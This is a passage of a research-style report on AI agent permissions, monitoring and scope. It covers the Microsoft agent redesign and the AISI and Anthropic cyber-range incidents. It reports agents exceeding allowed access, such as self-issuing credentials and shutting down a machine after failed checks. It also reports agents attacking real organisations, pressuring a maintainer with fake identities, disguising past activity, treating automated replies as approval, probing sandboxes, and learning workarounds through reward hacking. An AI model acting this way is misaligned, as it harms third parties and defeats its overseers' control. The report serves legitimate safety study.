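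The subset rule alone doesn't enforce a shared budget. Suppose the parent may spend £40 and starts three sub-agents, each with permission to spend £40. Each one stays within its parent's limit, but together they can spend £120. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that prevents this by reserving part of the shared limit before each transaction and then issuing a single-use credential. If one sub-agent has reserved £30, the others have £10 left between them.

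Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous in combination. If one sub-agent can read customer records and another can send emails, the pair can leak the records if they exchange messages. The company could place one policy around the whole group, as Shi and colleagues did with a coordinator and six sub-agents. Their policy blocked more than 95% of previously successful attacks. But a shared policy has to cover everything the group needs, so it may give individual agents more access than their tasks require. Limiting both the group and each agent seems safest.

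A company's checker can enforce these rules only on the company's own systems. Another business that the agent contacts needs some way to know whom it is dealing with. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes that a third party should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the agent has the permissions the action requires. The paper presents this as an extension of existing systems, such as the ones that let a calendar app read a user's events.

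The gym in the waiting-list case could have used such a credential to confirm that the agent was acting for Andrew. But the gym would still have had to fix its own software to protect the other member's place.

The US has no official standard yet for setting and enforcing AI agents' permissions. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Releases Concept Paper on AI Agent Identity, Authorization Controls*, it outlines a possible project to demonstrate how organisations can identify agents and control what they may do. Comments closed on 2 April. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the programme entry for a NIST talk on 10 November, reports more than 600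 formal responses. That shows a lot of interest, but a concept paper sets no requirements for companies to meet.

### When people approve everything

The safety of "ask a person," one of the checker's three decisions, depends on what the person does. In a post about its auto mode, Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code approve 93% of permission prompts. This figure doesn't show how many prompts they read, because a careful reader would also approve nearly all the requests if nearly all were harmless. To measure attention, a company could mix in some requests that a careful person should refuse and count how often users approve them.

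Still, such a high rate makes it easy to approve out of habit. Anthropic also reported in 2025 that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. Many actions inside a sandbox can't damage anything important, so the agent doesn't have to ask before taking them.

These two figures come from different groups of users. If both applied to the same 100 prompts, a user would refuse seven, and the sandbox would remove 84 and leave 16. If all seven bad requests are among those 16, the user has to refuse nearly half of what they see and will probably pay attention. If the sandbox removes prompts at random, only about one of the seven is left, and the other six actions happen without anyone's approval. Those actions may do no harm inside the sandbox, but to find out, a company would have to measure what the agent did without asking, as well as the reduction in prompts.

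Sometimes a delay works better than an approval prompt. When PocketOS lost its data, customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion request sent by software took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both. The delay lets people correct a mistake after noticing its effects, which is much easier than spotting it in advance among dozens of routine requests. A delay wouldn't help with an email or a payment that nobody can take back, so a prompt works better for those.

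### How Microsoft moved the controls

Azure SRE Agent is a Microsoft product that investigates and fixes faults in cloud services. It has access to live systems, so its designers can't rely on keeping it in a sealed copy. In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026), Microsoft's Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal describe four incidents that changed its design:

- When its access to a code repository expired, the agent obtained new credentials itself, with a researcher completing the login, and stored them.
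- It sent a test screenshot to a public website to have the text read.
- It found a customer's password in some code, repeated it in a report and saved it to memory with a note never to use it.
- It had to make five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. The logging service failed after the third check, and the agent shut the machine down anyway because the situation resembled an earlier one.

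Nobody was attacking the system in any of these cases. At the time, the harness, the credentials and the code the model wrote were all on the same machine, so the agent could inspect and interfere with the software that was supposed to control it.

Microsoft now runs the model's code in its own small virtual machine, which can't reach any outside address by default. Microsoft's documentation describes separate components for the agent's reasoning, tools, credentials and network traffic. Tools inside the virtual machine get a stand-in for each credential, and a program outside the machine replaces it with a real, short-lived credential as the request leaves. Each stand-in works only once, for one tool request, one destination and one operation, so an attacker who stole it would gain very little.

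This wouldn't have prevented the shutdown, because the agent had valid access to the machine. A person now has to approve every change to a live system, while the agent can read data freely and can't delete anything. Microsoft is building a separate guard that would let some changes through without approval, depending on the operation, the target and the evidence. It might allow a restart of a test machine that has clearly stopped responding, while the same command on an important server would need a person's approval.

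Microsoft says this is the least settled part of the design. It could be simpler to make some of the evidence a condition of the permission itself. For example, if the checker allows a shutdown only when five recent passes are on record, a missing log stops the shutdown, and no model has to judge whether three checks are enough.

Because several people share each agent, a junior employee could ask it to do something that only an administrator may do, and the agent might use its own wider access to comply. Security engineers call a program that someone can use in this way a "confused deputy". Microsoft addresses this by limiting each session to the authority of the person asking. Before the model starts work, that person's role determines which tools, memories and credentials are available, and the agent can't add to them.

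Microsoft's article gives no incident rates from before or after the redesign, so it is better evidence of how agents get around weak controls than of how well the new ones work. It also describes gaps that the company closed only recently. In one, the agent could still perform a blocked action through a different tool. In another, an outside tool could expand what it did after Microsoft had approved it, and nothing in the system would have detected the change. A permission list can stay the same while the tools behind it change, so someone has to keep checking what each entry allows.

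## Whether models stay within the scope they are given

Agents often end up with access their task doesn't need, through a broad permission, an open connection or a tool that does more than its description suggests. What they do with that access depends on whether the model keeps to the scope it was given. Testers can measure this only by leaving a gap between what the model can do and what it is allowed to do. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) left a wider gap than it had realised.

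### 122 runs with the internet on

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models, carried out to compare two cyber ranges. These are simulated networks where an agent has to break in and find a hidden piece of data. AISI gave the agents internet access to download tools. It also switched off the cyber classifiers, the filters that developers use to block hacking, to measure the models' full ability. Only the simulated networks were in scope.

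In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it admits that the outcome sometimes depended on an alert person rather than a technical barrier.

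Mythos 5 went out of scope in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%). The other five models had no such cases in 44 runs. These rates are less reliable because the runs weren't independent. One agent posted public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

An error in the prompt sometimes led an agent to conclude that it had to leave the intended scope to solve the task. But in some runs the agent went out of scope even though it had the instructions it needed. OpenAI adds that the prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but didn't explain how the agents could use the internet. AISI also hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed this instruction, which a human security tester certainly wouldn't need.

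The activity began on 25 July and continued until 28 July, when AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI had no monitor for watching the runs in real time and is now introducing one.

Some warning had come on 21 July, when AISI reported that every model it tested tried to cheat on its cybersecurity evaluations at least some of the time. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives a rate of 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI counts any out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action as cheating, so this figure can include actions far less serious than deceiving a software maintainer.

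### GPT-6 Astra in a simulation

In September, AISI published a test run entirely in a simulation, where an out-of-scope action couldn't affect anyone. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, again with the cyber classifiers off. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, the model first received a summary of earlier failed attempts. In 29.2% of runs, it then completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none.

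The percentages match 14 attacks in 48 runs for Astra and 3 in 48 for Sol, although larger samples could give the same figures. If each model had 48 runs, the true rate could be from about 18% to 43% for Astra and from 2% to 17% for Sol. It would then be fairly clear that Astra's rate is higher, but the size of the difference would be uncertain.

A model needs skill to complete such an attack, so an older model might have a lower rate because it tried and failed. But AISI also found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activities in general at a higher rate, so skill probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

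Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither of the older models ever did. It got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. It's hard to blame the model entirely, because "use your best judgement" is a poor answer to a request to attack someone. A harness that can't reach a person should deny the request.

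AISI also tried a stricter prompt that limited the scope to a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets, so unclear wording can't explain all of its out-of-scope attacks.

By contrast, OpenAI's system card for Astra, the safety document that accompanies a new model, says Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. The company also reports a simulation that used more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. In realistic browsing and office settings, OpenAI found Astra significantly less likely than Sol to make unauthorised transactions, lose data or get around controls.

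Both sets of results could be right. Most Codex tasks presumably have a legitimate solution, while AISI studied a hacking exercise after earlier attempts had failed. But a post from the software security company Socket, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, points out that the system card also describes outside tests in which Astra attempted these attacks. It adds that OpenAI left these findings out of its launch announcement.

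On 28 September, the day AISI published its results, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' account of that report, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico links the decision to the same sort of behaviour that AISI found. OpenAI evidently considered the problem serious enough to shelve the release, but outsiders can't tell how unreliable the model was without the test results.

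### Anthropic revises its explanation

In July, Anthropic described its own three incidents as closer to operational failures. The models seemed to have attacked real companies because they thought the companies were part of the exercise. This account relied on the models' chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that used several other methods and put more of the blame on the models.

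It also disclosed the fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognised that the task had become impossible and tried to end it. The command for giving up didn't work because Anthropic had misconfigured the harness. The model tried to give up seven more times, but it also kept looking for ways to reach the target. It eventually broke into an outside party's machine and read one person's personal information.

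Anthropic's first search had missed this case, so the company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. The scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. This process found all four known incidents and nothing else as severe. That is reassuring, but four known cases are a small test for a search of this size. Claude may also be a lenient reviewer. When Anthropic gave the Mythos 5 transcript to a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.8, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions. It flagged about 50% when it had to judge the actions and their results without seeing Mythos 5's reasoning.

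The assessment identifies two problems in the models, biased reasoning (interpreting evidence selectively, in ways that justify carrying on) and recklessness (continuing a task even when this could cause harm).

To look for bias, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the tool results the model had received, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly identified such signs in only three cases, about 1%. It could recognise the evidence but explained it away or ignored it once it was committed to a plan.

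Anthropic then rewound the transcript to just before the model committed to publishing its malicious package, changed one detail and let the model continue. When given stronger evidence that the internet was real, Mythos 5 noted that the target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%. But it took out-of-scope actions in about 45% of reruns either way. Only an explicit statement that the server was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish in 22% of reruns.

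Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that the company it had found was real, but assumed that the organisers of the exercise had arranged access. When given proof that the company was a long-established business, the model still engaged with the company's site in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% without it. A notice on the system that access wasn't permitted reduced this to 23%, mostly harmless reading, and a message from the operator prohibiting access reduced it to zero. When Anthropic asked the model who had authorised it to attack a real company, it conceded every time that nobody had.

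So an instruction that would stop one model may be irrelevant to another. Opus 4.7 needed to be told what it was authorised to do, while Mythos 5 often carried on after acknowledging that its actions might cause harm.

The timing of an instruction also matters. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it received before acting, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. The runs in the incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so a scope statement at the beginning may have had little influence by the end. A harness could repeat the scope before every risky action, but this experiment covered too few turns to show whether repetition would keep working.

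Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks in these four incidents, and no attempts to conceal what the models had done. But its assessment doesn't cover the AISI incident, in which, according to AISI, an agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged it in public. The finding about concealment therefore doesn't apply to everything Mythos 5 did that summer.

Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks and gives METR access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. AISI has said it also intends to work with METR on a review. By late November 2026, METR did not appear to have published findings from the investigation or the review.

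### How training can reward the wrong habit

When a training task has no honest solution but a workaround passes the automatic check, reinforcement learning can reward the workaround by mistake. If this happens often enough, the model may learn to treat any restriction as an obstacle to the reward.

Anthropic tested this idea by training a model on 80 real training environments where it could cheat, then placing it in a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face. The model attacked the simulated company in 38% of runs, while none of Anthropic's ordinary models did. Such training can evidently make a model go much further out of scope.

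That doesn't prove it caused the behaviour of Mythos 5, whose training included many sound environments as well as some flawed ones. Anthropic found mild forms of biased reasoning in roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes for its recent models. The rate didn't rise during training, though it probably would have if training had consistently rewarded the habit. The company found no single root cause.

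Training on fake websites may also have contributed. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest behaviour by saying that its surroundings were simulated. In one case it used a colleague's credit card without clear permission. The surroundings were simulated, so nobody lost money, but a model that learns to assume this when in doubt will sometimes do so on the real internet.

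One remedy is to repair the training tasks. In April 2026, before any of these incidents came to light, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of them for faults and reinstated those only after fixing them. The review missed some faults, partly because human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

Another approach is to reward a model for stopping. Anthropic creates tasks with a legitimate obstacle that makes success impossible, and rewards the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few early tasks of this kind and one without them, and released the version without them because staff found it much more usable. Anthropic had also penalized that version for asking unnecessary questions, which may have made it less likely to check its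 scope. The company now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake.

In a later experiment, it continued training a partly trained copy of Mythos 5 on a wider range of these tasks. The average score fell from about 5.2 to 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning. The released Mythos 5 scored about 4.1. Each average came from 60 simulated runs that another model graded, so the direction of the effect is more convincing than its exact size.

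A much simpler remedy worked well in the incident with the internal research model, whose target had shut down partway through the exercise. Anthropic changed the instructions to offer a command for ending an impossible task, with no penalty if the model gave a valid reason. In every rerun from the point where the model discovered that the target was gone, it gave up within four turns. When reruns began later, while the model was already working out whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of them. The command seems to work best if the model has not yet found another plan.

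### Operators' errors or a disposition in the models

Simon Willison, a software developer, was most surprised that AISI had run its agents without network restrictions. Since AISI had also disabled the classifiers, he found it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Bruce Schneier (2026) instead calls the attacks "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way nobody wanted.

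The case for blaming the operators is strong. They left connections open, set impossible tasks, failed to state the scope and, in one case, gave the model a broken command for quitting. Anthropic believes its incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

But these errors are not the whole explanation, because different models behave quite differently in the same conditions. Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise that could be solved only by going out of scope, and a set of ordinary software tasks that could be completed only by probing or breaking the sandbox boundary. The table shows how often each model took a severely harmful action in the exercise and how often it tried to cross the boundary in the software tasks.

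| Claude model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Attempts to cross the sandbox boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

These differences must come largely from the models, since the operator's choices were much the same for all of them. Together with the training experiments, they are strong evidence that some models are more disposed to go out of scope than others.

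Staying in scope doesn't seem to be a single trait. Mythos 5.1 never tried to cross the sandbox boundary in the software tasks but caused severe simulated harm in a third of the hacking runs. Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, but Anthropic's own figures put Sonnet 4.6 higher. A buyer would have to ask whether a model stays in scope on a specific kind of task.

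In every case the agent was trying to complete its assigned task and treated other people's systems as a means of doing so. The disposition therefore needn't involve hostility or a hidden aim. This makes the problem easier to study than a secret plan would be, but it doesn't make the outcome much better for the systems' owners.

Fixing the environment should come first, since operators can close a connection today, while retraining a model takes much longer. It can't be the only fix, because people will make more mistakes. AISI tightened its controls on internet access after July, and the internet was off when it later tested GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest simulated network. But Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that another setup error gave both models more access inside the simulated network than AISI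 had intended. The error did no harm, because everything the models could reach was part of the simulation.

### From test runs to ordinary use

The results from these tests can't be read as failure rates for agents at work. A rough way to see why is to split the risk in two:

P(out-of-scope action) ≈ P(tempting situation) × P(action | tempting situation)

A tempting situation is one where the agent can't finish the task within its scope but could by going outside it. Anthropic's and AISI's tests create such situations on purpose, so they mostly estimate how often agents go out of scope once they are in one. Anthropic says it doesn't know how often these conditions arise in real use. If one ordinary job in 2,000 is like this, which is an invented figure, and the agent goes out of scope in 30% of those jobs, the overall rate is about 1 in 6,700. A company that runs a million jobs a year would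 still have about 150 cases.

The 30% figure is also uncertain, because Anthropic ran its simulations with an AI auditor that tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates. Help Net Security reports that the main limitation of AISI's Astra results is that the model may have detected the simulation, though the institute thinks Astra might attempt the same behaviour outside one.

Anthropic thinks the behaviour in its four incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked Claude to carry out a cyberattack and the usual safeguards are on. It tested those safeguards by replaying the three incidents from July. The cyber classifiers from Claude Fable 5, a publicly released model, would have blocked all three. The classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked 66% of the actions by Mythos 5 and 55% of those by Opus 4.7, but only 7% of those by the internal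 research model, possibly because that model's actions looked like a normal hacking exercise.

This argument is stronger for cyberattacks than for going out of scope in general. The sandbox tests in the table involved ordinary software and data work, and most of the models tried to cross the boundary fairly often. The agent that deleted the PocketOS database was also doing a routine job.

The hundredfold fall that Muller cites from OpenAI, measured with ChatGPT's public harness and system prompt, suggests that the disposition depends heavily on how an operator sets up the model. If so, a rate measured with a research harness could greatly overstate the risk to customers. But the remaining risk also depends on the original rate. If that were 10%, a hundredfold fall would leave one case in 1,000 runs. The comparison is also OpenAI's own and concerns cybersecurity tests, so it may not hold for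 a coding agent with a company's credentials.

Large samples of ordinary tasks are more informative about customers' risk, so OpenAI's simulation with Codex tasks is useful even though OpenAI has an interest in the result. If a model attempted 54,000 independent tasks without leaving its scope, we could be 95% confident that the true rate of violations on similar tasks was below about 1 in 18,000. Developers could learn more from their customers' actual work, but to count violations there, they would need to know what each customer had authorised, and many customers never write that down.
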